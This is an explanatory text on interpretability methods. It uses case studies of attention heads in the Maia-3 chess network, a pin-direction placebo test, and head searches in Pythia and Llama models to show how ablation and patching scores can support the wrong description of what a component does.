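In July 2026, Litman reported that removing one attention head from a chess network hurt a particular tactic about twenty times as much as removing any other head in its layer. The score was correct and looked like strong evidence that the head computes the tactic, but Litman's further tests a month later showed that this description was wrong. The head also affects many moves that don't involve the tactic, and it does almost nothing for the same tactic when a different piece carries it out.

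### A network that predicts human moves

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, a family of three networks that predict which move a human player will make. They trained the networks on online games, and even the smallest, with 5 million parameters, predicts the player's move correctly 55.4% of the time. The players' ratings are part of the input, so the same weights can imitate weak or strong players. Like Leela, the chess network from the look-ahead studies, Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares as one position in its input.

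To score a move, the network computes a query vector for the starting square and a key vector for the destination, and takes their scaled dot product:

logit(move) = q_from · k_to / √d

Maia-3's attention heads also add a bias to each attention score before the softmax. The network computes this bias from the whole board, and the bias can follow the geometry of chess, for example by favoring squares a rook's move away.

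The tactic is the knight fork. A knight moves in an L shape, two squares in one direction and one to the side, and can jump over other pieces. In a fork, it attacks two valuable pieces at once. Litman studied only forks of the king and queen, the most powerful kind. The opponent must respond immediately to the attack on the king, so the knight can capture the queen on the next move.

Litman used the smallest network, which has 8 layers with 8 heads each, and set it to imitate very strong players. The positions came from online games in which someone had played such a fork. Litman left out forks that captured a piece or let the opponent take the knight immediately.

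### Removing the queen or moving the king

Litman first used the logit lens to look for the layer at which the fork becomes a likely move. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. In 92% of 500 positions, the fork's logit first rose above 2.5 right after the attention heads of layer 5 (counting from 0). For the network's second-best move, this happened in only about 18% of positions, so layer 5 isn't simply where every strong move becomes likely.

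Litman then edited the boards to separate the fork's two threats. Deleting the enemy queen leaves a knight move that only gives check, and moving the enemy king to a safe square leaves one that only attacks the queen.

| Board | Check? | Attack on the queen? | Logit first rises above 2.5 in layer 5's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fork | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| Queen deleted | Yes | No | 70% |
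| King moved | No | Yes | 32% |
| Neither target | No | No | 6% |

After Litman deleted the queen, the knight move was still the network's first choice in only 172 of the 500 positions (34%). Yet the move's logit rose above 2.5 at layer 5 in about twice as many positions. Litman therefore suggested that the network uses layer 5 to resolve forcing moves, which the opponent has to answer at once.

The four boards also allow a test of whether a fork is more than the sum of its parts. If L is the logit of the knight move, the interaction term is

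I = L(fork) − L(check only) − L(queen attack only) + L(neither)

For example, suppose the logit is 1 with neither target, 4 with only the check and 3 with only the queen attack. The check then adds 3 and the queen attack adds 2, so if the two effects simply added, the fork's logit would be 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If it is 7.5 instead, I is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5.

The value of I was near zero at most depths and rose to about 1.5 at the end. Litman concluded that the network mostly builds a fork by adding a check and a queen attack. That may be true of most layers, but a final difference of 1.5 isn't negligible, because it multiplies the fork's odds against other moves by about 4.5.

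Anything the network adds equally to all four logits cancels out of I. All four boards have the same knight move, so a contribution that the network makes to knight moves in general can't show up in I.

### Removing head 5

Litman next removed the heads of layer 5 one at a time, in 100 fork positions. The hook was after the output projection W_O, where the heads' outputs are already mixed, so Litman calculated each head's contribution from the weights and subtracted it. This avoids the mistake that Huang found in other code.

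| | Head 5 | Any other head in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in the fork's logit | −2.94 | At most 0.14 in size |
| Positions where the fork lost first place | 62 of 100 | At most 11 of 100 |

A drop of 2.94 divides the fork's odds by about 19 relative to any move whose logit stays the same. The drop had a standard deviation of 1.27 across the 100 positions, so the standard error of the average is about 0.13. The August post and an announcement of Litman's software for studying chess networks both give the drop as 2.78, and neither explains the difference. When Litman removed heads from every layer, using 300 forks, head 5 of layer 5 again had by far the largest effect.

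Litman took these results as strong evidence that the head computes forks, but warned that every position involved a knight move. The attention pattern is another reason for caution. Head 5's bias has almost exactly the shape of a knight's possible moves, and Monroe and colleagues found that in the largest Maia-3 network, a square's bias pattern stays fairly similar from one board to another (average correlation 0.77). The head could therefore show a knight-shaped pattern whether or not there is anything to fork.

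### Changing the piece and the threat

In the August post, Litman removed the same head while the network evaluated other kinds of move. As in earlier ablations, a negative Δ means the head had supported the move.

| Move | Positions | Mean Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Knight forks king and queen | 100 | −2.94 |
| Pawn forks king and queen | 250 | +0.10 |
| Knight makes an empty threat against a queen | 400 | +0.56 |
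| Knight makes an empty threat against a rook | 400 | +0.13 |
| Knight makes an empty threat against a bishop | 400 | −0.01 |
| Knight makes an empty threat against a pawn | 400 | −0.11 |

Removing head 5 hardly affected pawn forks, even though they use the same tactic. An empty threat is an attack the opponent can safely ignore or easily answer. The head suppressed empty threats against queens most and slightly promoted those against pawns.

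Litman then sorted other knight moves in two ways. A "good" move was the network's first choice, and a "bad" one ranked at least ten places lower, with a probability of at most 2%. An "attacking" move created a new threat against a piece that was undefended or worth more than a knight, while a "quiet" one created no new attack. Litman excluded captures, promotions, checks and blunders.

| Mean Δ | Quiet | Attacking |
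|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| Bad | +0.78 | +0.27 |

In Litman's new description, the head promotes knight moves more strongly when they create a more valuable threat, and suppresses those that achieve nothing. A fork of king and queen is the knight move it promotes most strongly.

### A correct effect and a wrong description

These results are consistent with the original score. Removing head 5 does lower the logit of knight forks by almost 3. But a score measures an effect on the inputs tested, and several accounts of what the head does can explain the same effect.

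| Result | Head detects forks | Head supports all knight moves | Head grades knight moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight forks, −2.94 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Pawn forks, +0.10 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Empty threats against a queen, +0.56 | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't fit | Fits |

Testing more knight forks could not have shown which of the three accounts was right. Joshi and colleagues call such a group of hypotheses an equivalence class and compare it to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at or weighing the filings won't tell them apart, but holding a magnet near them will. They also note that if two properties always change together in the data, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, a method can't recover them separately. In the original Maia-3 experiment, every fork was also a knight move, and the pawn forks were the first inputs to separate the two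 properties.

Head 5 scored much higher than the other heads, which shows that the effect belongs to this head and isn't general damage from removing any head. But this comparison didn't reveal the mistake, which was about which moves the head affects. Finding it required testing the head on other moves.

Even a standard measure of specificity could have missed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, defines a component's necessity for a behavior as the share of performance that the model loses when researchers ablate the component:

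necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation) / (performance before ablation)

If the fork was the first choice in all 100 positions before the intervention, head 5's necessity for choosing it is 1 − 38/100 = 0.62. The review separately defines specificity by how much the intervention affects other behaviors. Head 5 would look highly specific to knight forks when compared with pawn moves, but much less so when compared with other knight moves, because the intervention shifts some of those by as much as 0.78.

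Litman could have copied head 5's output from the edited board with neither target into the original fork position, but the posts report no such patch. This would have been a sharper test because both boards have the same knight move, so anything the head adds to that move regardless of its targets would cancel out. The remaining Δ would measure only what depends on the king and queen.

### Does the new description hold up?

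The largest contrast in the table of good and bad moves is also the hardest to interpret, because Litman used the network's own output to decide which moves were good. Removing any head that contributes to the output could lower the moves that the network ranks high and raise those it ranks low. The posts don't discuss this problem, and the argument below is based on the design, not on an experiment.

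Suppose a network has three heads, and each adds +1 or −1 to a move's logit at random. We label a move good if the total is positive and bad if it is negative. Among good moves, the total is +3 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise, so it averages 1.5, or 0.5 per head. Removing any one head therefore gives an average Δ of −0.5 on good moves and +0.5 on bad ones. All three heads appear to distinguish good moves from bad ones, although their outputs are random.

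With 64 such heads, as many as the smallest Maia-3 network has, the average would shrink to about 0.1 in size. Most of head 5's values in the table are several times larger, but this comparison is rough. In a real network, the heads whose contributions vary most will show the widest gap between good and bad moves, whatever the reason for the variation. Head 5 already had an unusually large effect on knight moves, so we'd expect a wide gap.

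The posts report this table only for head 5. The same table for the other heads would show how much of the pattern is unusual, though it wouldn't remove the bias. There are two better ways to classify the moves:

- Rank them with head 5 removed, then measure what the head adds. In the toy network, this makes the average Δ zero for both groups.
- Rank them with an independent chess engine such as Stockfish. Litman's later paper mentions strong engines as a source of ground truth for chess networks.

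The difference between attacking and quiet moves is better evidence, because it depends on the board. Among good moves, Δ was 0.37 lower for attacking moves than for quiet ones, and among bad moves it was 0.51 lower. These differences are smaller than the gap of about 1.0 between good and bad moves. They could still reflect the network's own ranking if, for instance, the bad attacking moves tended to rank higher than the bad quiet ones.

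The results for empty threats don't depend directly on the network's ranking either, but Litman defines an empty threat loosely, as an attack on a piece that is defended or can move away. A knight that attacks a defended queen usually makes a real threat, because trading a knight for a queen wins material. In the table of good and bad moves, Litman counted an attack on a more valuable piece as genuine. The "empty" attacks on queens may therefore be an unusual group, perhaps with many positions where the opponent can capture the knight. If so, +0.56 might reflect how bad those moves are rather than the value of the attacked piece.

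Two other claims in the new description go further than the evidence. Litman writes that the head doesn't affect the moves of any other piece, but gives figures only for pawn forks. Litman also describes the head as mainly suppressing pointless moves, although its effect on forks is almost four times as large. Pointless moves are far more common than forks, so the head's total effect on them may be larger in an ordinary game, but the posts don't measure this.

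The scores also do not show whether head 5 computes a move's value itself or passes on a value that earlier layers computed. Path patching from earlier heads into head 5 might help distinguish the two.

The pawn forks are still a good reason to reject the original description. The new description is plausible but less well supported, and the evidence for it comes from one author's posts about the smallest Maia-3 network at a high skill setting.

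### The same question in a larger network

In a follow-up, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 network, which has 8 layers of 16 heads each. Litman removed each head in turn on 500 forks by each of four piece types (pawns, knights, bishops and rooks), at 19 skill settings from 700 to 2500.

No single head dominated knight forks as head 5 had in the smaller network. L2H8 contributed to forks by all four pieces, and removing it lowered the logits of those forks by about 0.5 to 0.75 at every skill setting. L5H2 and L7H12 contributed to knight forks, and their effects grew four to eight times as the rating rose. At a rating of 2500, the two accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads on knight forks. The total sums absolute values, so it includes both heads that support the fork and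 heads that oppose it.

A researcher might have credited knight forks to L2H8 after testing only weak play, or to the two later heads after testing only strong play. L2H8 also passes the test that head 5 failed, because it supports forks by other pieces. But the follow-up reports the effects of individual heads only for forks, so L2H8 could still support many other moves, which would make "fork head" the wrong label again. Litman's candidate explanation is that L2H8 computes something reusable, such as the location of pieces worth attacking.

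The follow-up also used the edited boards again, this time to measure how deep in the network the important heads are. For each move, Litman averaged the layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect:

average depth = Σ (layer × |Δ|) / Σ |Δ|

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.86 layers for knight forks, 0.40 for checks alone and 0.34 for queen attacks alone. The July post had reported that a fork was mostly the sum of its parts, but Litman considers this result consistent with a fork being more than the sum, since 0.86 is larger than the other two increases combined (0.74). However, average depth is a ratio, so changes in it needn't add up even when the logits do, and this measure can't show whether the network has a separate representation of forks.

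### A placebo direction

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, found a similar problem in another chess transformer. This network has 270 million parameters and plays without search, by predicting how good each move is. The paper's experiments change a direction in the network's activations rather than the output of an attention head.

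The paper is about absolute pins, in which a piece stands between its own king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen and can't legally leave the line because that would expose the king. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether a piece was pinned in this way, and it performed much better than probes on the raw board, on an untrained network or with random labels. The researchers then calculated the average difference between activations with and without a pin. Patching activations along that direction changed the network's predictions of how good the moves were.

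Two controls weakened the case that the network uses this direction to account for pins. In one, the researchers made a placebo direction from a broader property, whether a king is in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. Every absolute pin has this alignment, but many positions with the alignment have no pin, for example because several pieces stand in between. Patching by the same amount along the placebo direction had a larger effect than patching along the original one, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular.

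The pin direction may still have a role despite the placebo result. The alignment of a king and an enemy piece matters in chess, so responding to it may be useful to the network. But the output can evidently change just as much without a change along the pin direction, so the size of the effect doesn't show that the network was responding to pins. Lin and Liu describe an earlier case from 2024, in which patching the apparently correct direction changed a model's behavior as expected, but so did activating a perpendicular direction.

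The other control concerned the output measure. The network sorts its predictions into buckets by value. Patching often moved a prediction into another bucket but rarely changed the move that the network recommended. For example, suppose the network gives three moves winning chances of 61%, 52% and 41%, and a patch lowers each by 5 points. If the buckets are 10 points wide (40–50%, 50–60% and so on), all three predictions drop one bucket, but the first move is still the best.

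The evidence from Maia-3 is stronger on this point, because removing head 5 displaced the fork as the model's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. The pin study and the original fork experiment both relied on controls that were too weak. A random direction has no particular connection to kings and pins, and most of the other heads in layer 5 may have little to do with knight moves. The placebo direction and the knight moves that weren't forks were harder tests because they shared a property that could explain the effect.

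## Do heads found on constructed pairs matter for other inputs?

Contrastive pairs are artificial, and a head's score on them describes only its effect on the kind of prompt the researchers used. A head found on short, rigid prompts might not matter on ordinary text, just as head 5 in the chess network supported knight forks but not pawn forks.

In early tests on language models, many heads found on one set of prompts also mattered on others. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that the circuit for the indirect-object task shares about 78% of its heads with the circuit for naming the color of one object from a list. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit on variants of the prompt, including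 some on which the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described should fail. The circuit still worked, using all its original components and some additional connections. In all these tasks, though, the model copies a word from the prompt, so the results may not extend to very different inputs.

### An experiment with meaningless symbols

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tests a much larger change in input. It uses strings of symbols to find heads among the 384 in Pythia-410M, then checks whether the same heads matter when the model weighs evidence in English sentences.

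Each symbolic prompt contains 200 letters, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. The model then has to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The output measure is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful". The count effect E is the change in this measure when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. The letters come in four orders: all the Bs first, all the Cs first, alternating (with the surplus letters at the end), or shuffled.

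Li and colleagues score a set of heads in two ways, always changing the heads' outputs at the last position of the prompt. "Shrink" measures how much of the count effect disappears when they set those outputs to zero:

shrink = 1 − |E after ablation| / |E|

"Match" measures how well the heads can reproduce the count effect. Li and colleagues replace the heads' outputs with their average outputs at the other count. If G is how far this moves the logit difference in the direction of the other count, then

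match = 1 − |E − G| / |E|

They calculate match in both directions, from 150 Bs to 50 and from 50 to 150, and take the average.

Suppose the logit difference is 1 with 50 Bs and 3 with 150, so E = 2. Ablation changes these values to 1.5 and 1.9, leaving an effect of 0.4, so shrink is 0.8. Inserting the 150-B outputs into the 50-B run raises the logit difference from 1 to 2.6, so G = 1.6 and match is 0.8. Inserting the 50-B outputs into the 150-B run lowers it from 3 to 1.8, so G = 1.2 and match is 0.6. The average match is 0.7.

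G/E is the recovery score from earlier sections, so match = 1 − |1 − recovery|. Match equals recovery up to 1, then falls if the patch overshoots. For example, recoveries of 2.5 and −0.5 both give a match of −0.5. A negative match can mean that the patch moved the answer the wrong way, or that it moved the answer the right way but more than twice as far as it should have.

Each score can reveal a problem that the other misses. If ablation damages the model so badly that it has no preference between the words at any count, shrink is a perfect 1, even if the ablated heads carry no information about the count. Patching can detect this. A set of heads can also have a high match even though other heads would preserve the count effect if the set were removed, which ablation can detect.

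### Searching for a set of heads

Li and colleagues search in three steps:

1. They calculate each head's direct contribution to the logit difference and keep the 192 heads whose contribution changes most with the count.
2. They ablate and patch each of these heads separately, and keep the 48 with the best average of shrink and match.
3. They build a set one head at a time, always adding the head that gives the whole set the best average. They stop when shrink reaches 0.85 and match reaches 0.70, or at 12 heads.

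Step 3 is a greedy search, because it adds the best next head without considering later additions. Scoring the whole set each time accounts for heads that duplicate or depend on each other. It also reveals heads that make a set worse. In an exhaustive check of pools of eight heads, 17–31% of possible additions lowered the combined score.

Giving both scores equal weight changes which heads the search finds. Averaged over the four orders, a search for shrink alone gave a shrink of 0.89 but a match of only 0.65. A search for match alone gave a shrink of 0.73 and a match of 0.90, and the balanced search gave a shrink of 0.84 and a match of 0.87.

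Step 1 of the search considers only direct contributions, so it could exclude a head that works entirely through later heads before anyone has ablated or patched it.

### How much of the count effect do the heads explain?

| Order of letters | Count effect E | Heads in the set | Shrink | Match | Shrink, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
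| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

Ablating 1 to 12 of the model's 384 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the count effect. Ablating randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, removed 2–7%.

Li and colleagues chose the heads on one batch of prompts and tested them on another, but for three of the four orders the two batches were identical because the order and counts determine the whole prompt. For example, there is only one way to write 50 Bs followed by 150 Cs. Only the shuffled order provides new prompts at the same counts.

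The tests at other counts are therefore more informative. Li and colleagues kept each set fixed and compared 0 Bs with 150, 25 with 175, and 75 with 125. Ablation removed an average of 61–84% of these effects, depending on the order. They also varied the number of Bs from 0 to 200 in steps of 10, and ablation made the logit difference 65–90% less sensitive to the count. The heads clearly respond to counts other than the two used to find them.

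### The same letters in a different order

Changing the number of Bs also changes where the letters are. Going from 50 Bs to 150 turns the letters in slots 51 to 150 from C to B, whether the Bs or the Cs come first. Only the letters around those slots differ, yet the count effect is 0.24 in one case and 1.97 in the other. This is a real example of the problem with head D in the toy model, whose effect depended on a slot that was the same in both inputs.

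Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate count from position. In another test, they kept the counts fixed and changed only the order, which shifted the logit difference by 0.32 to 1.85. Order alone can therefore matter about as much as count.

Heads chosen for one order often worked poorly on another. The table shows the match for each combination.

| Heads chosen on | Tested on Bs first | Cs first | Alternating | Shuffled |
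|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first (1 head) | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cs first (12 heads) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Alternating (3 heads) | −0.47 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled (about 7 heads) | −0.91 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The sets differ in size, which gives the 12-head set an advantage. In separate runs with eight heads from each order, the match between different orders still ranged from −0.84 to +0.89.

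The 12 heads chosen on prompts with the Cs first do not include head 10.2, the only head chosen on prompts with the Bs first. Both sets nearly reproduce the count effect on prompts with the Bs first, so different sets can have a match close to 1. The 12 heads are all in later layers than head 10.2, which may act partly through them, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Small effects make scores fragile

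The negative numbers in the table come from the order with the smallest count effect, E, and may not be the worst failures. Shrink and match both divide by E, so an error of 0.1 in the logit difference can change a score by 0.42 when E is 0.24 but by only 0.03 when E is 3.18.

The three heads chosen on alternating letters are 10.2, 17.3 and 15.10. One of them has a match of 0.97 when patched alone with the Bs first, but patching all three lowers the match to −0.47. Multiplying 1 − match by E gives the error in logits. With the Bs first, the three heads miss the count effect by 1.47 × 0.24 ≈ 0.35 logits. With the Cs first, their match is higher, at +0.23, but they miss by 0.77 × 1.97 ≈ 1.5 logits, over four times as much.

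The same caution applies to the near-perfect scores of head 10.2, since a single head only had to account for a shift of 0.24. But the result for this order didn't depend much on the replacement value. Across eight combinations of ablation and patching methods, shrink was at least 0.81 and match at least 0.84. Reporting E next to every normalized score would let readers see which scores are fragile.

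### From symbols to sentences

In the English test, each prompt contains 16 reports about an item that is in one of two states, such as open or closed. Some reports are direct ("the item is open") and others rule out the alternative ("the item is not closed"). Each state word appears eight times in the reports, so the model can't succeed by counting words. The reports are followed by a question about whether more of them indicate one state than the other. Li and colleagues ask each question both ways round, so the right answer is "yes" once and "no" once.

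They chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts, this time with "yes" and "no" as the two answers, and ablated them on the English prompts. For comparison, they also chose eight heads using English prompts with different state words and phrasing.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | |
| Eight chosen on English prompts | 62.0% | 15.2 |
| Eight chosen on symbolic prompts | 69.0% | 8.2 |
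| Eight random heads from the same layers | 76.4% | 0.8 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the heads chosen on symbols account for about 30% of the accuracy above chance, and those chosen on English for about 56%. On average, the two sets of eight heads had between three and four in common.

This is good evidence that symbolic prompts can identify heads that matter for sentences, but weaker evidence that these heads weigh evidence. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads may simply help produce one of those two words. Li and colleagues say that their experiments can't rule this out, and their other results give some reason to suspect it. Heads chosen with "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when the measure was "yes" against "no", but only 38% when it was "cat" against "dog". In a wider test with 256 random word pairs and all four orders, only 6% of the combinations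 reached both search thresholds.

A yes-or-no question that involves no counting would be a useful control. If ablating the eight heads reduced the model's performance on it just as much, their effect would have little to do with weighing reports.

A larger version of the English test, with more states and phrasings, gave drops of 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and 4.9 in GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is hard to interpret because the model answered both versions of a question correctly only 46% of the time, and a rule that ignores the reports can reach 50%.

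### Causing the answer and representing the concept

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that when a head has a large effect on a task in several formats, its output usually represents the task differently in each format. The study covered seven relations between words, such as opposites, causes and plurals, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: examples in English, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

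They gave every head two scores. The causal score is the function-vector score that Yin and Steinhardt used. It measures how much a head's average output helps the model give the right answer when the examples are scrambled.

The second score involves no intervention. Opiełka and colleagues recorded each head's output on 1,050 prompts and calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They correlated these similarities with a table that contains 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for pairs that don't, regardless of format. A head gets a high score if its output for "hot → cold" resembles its output for a multiple-choice question about opposites more than its output for an English example about plurals.

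The table shows how many heads the two rankings share. The last row is the number we'd expect if the rankings were unrelated, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Top 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |
| Top 100, by chance | 10 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

The heads that rank at the very top for one property rarely do so for the other. But the two top-100 lists share at least about three times as many heads as expected by chance, so the properties are related.

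Opiełka and colleagues then tested the effect of each group by summing the average outputs of its top heads and adding the result to the residual stream on new prompts. Each prompt was ambiguous because it contained three examples of one relation followed by two translations from English to French. Without the added vector, the models tend to translate. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the added vector came from prompts about opposites.

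| Format the vector came from | Causal heads | Format-invariant heads |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French examples | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with an opening bracket. The causal heads thus carry the relation and the format together. Across relations and models, they usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while the invariant heads had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed.

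These results don't show that the invariant heads influence the model's answers in normal use. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the added vectors by 10 or 15, depending on the model, which is far more than the heads contribute. The invariant heads also had almost no effect on prompts without examples. The researchers suggest that these heads can strengthen a task already in the prompt but can't introduce one, or that they are a backup circuit.

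The causal score can miss heads that work only in combination. Ablating the invariant heads together, with and without the causal heads, would test the backup idea more directly.

Opiełka and colleagues checked whether patching within a single format had biased the search towards format-specific heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, they copied head outputs from one format into another and ranked the heads again. Each new top five included one to four of the original causal heads and none of the top five invariant heads. They conclude that the same causal heads drive the task in every format. The evidence is weak for multiple-choice prompts, where copying in a head's output from another format never raised the probability of the right answer by more than about 0.02. The largest effect of copying from multiple-choice prompts into English examples was 0.23.

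### Examples and instructions

A prompt can also convey the same task through examples or an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of causal score to find the 20 strongest heads for each format. For instructions, they patched into prompts that began with uninformative text instead: random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.

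The two lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after instruction tuning. Two random lists would typically share none or one. Single heads also had smaller effects with instructions than with examples, so the models seem to use more heads, each contributing less, when given instructions.

Davidson and colleagues then took the heads found with instructions, averaged their outputs on prompts with examples, and used the sum of these averages to induce the task. They also tried the reverse. Both mixed combinations worked less well than the matching ones, but the first usually lost less accuracy. They take this as a sign that the heads found with instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads found with examples are less useful for instructions.

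The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the prompts that receive the patch also differ. Shuffled examples still show the model what an answer looks like, whereas a passage from Wikipedia doesn't suggest that there is a task. Some of the heads found with instructions might therefore signal only that the model should perform some task. But the three kinds of uninformative text led to similar lists of heads, even though one of them, instructions for other tasks, does suggest a task.

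### When do different heads mean a different mechanism?

Two searches can return different components even when the model does the same thing in both cases. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task in five Pythia models. They varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data and searched for a circuit three times in each frequency band.

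The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found in only one frequency band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits in these models differed in both structure and function.

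A low overlap therefore needs a baseline. When Li and colleagues repeated their search on differently shuffled letters, the resulting sets shared between 56% and 86% of the heads that appeared in either set. The sets chosen on symbols and on English shared about 30%, which seems to be lower than search noise alone would produce. However, the sets in the first comparison varied slightly in size. Testing one set on the other task, as Li and colleagues did, is more informative than comparing lists.

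Overlap can still help predict whether a model will succeed on a new kind of input. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 language models that are good at sums in digits but much worse at the same sums in words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. They used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each format. In every model, the English neurons overlapped most with those for digits, and models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish.

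The same neurons also helped predict which individual sums a model would get right. When a sum written in words hardly engaged the neurons for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely, but the model still often failed. De Varda and colleagues studied neurons in MLPs, so the pattern may not hold for attention heads.
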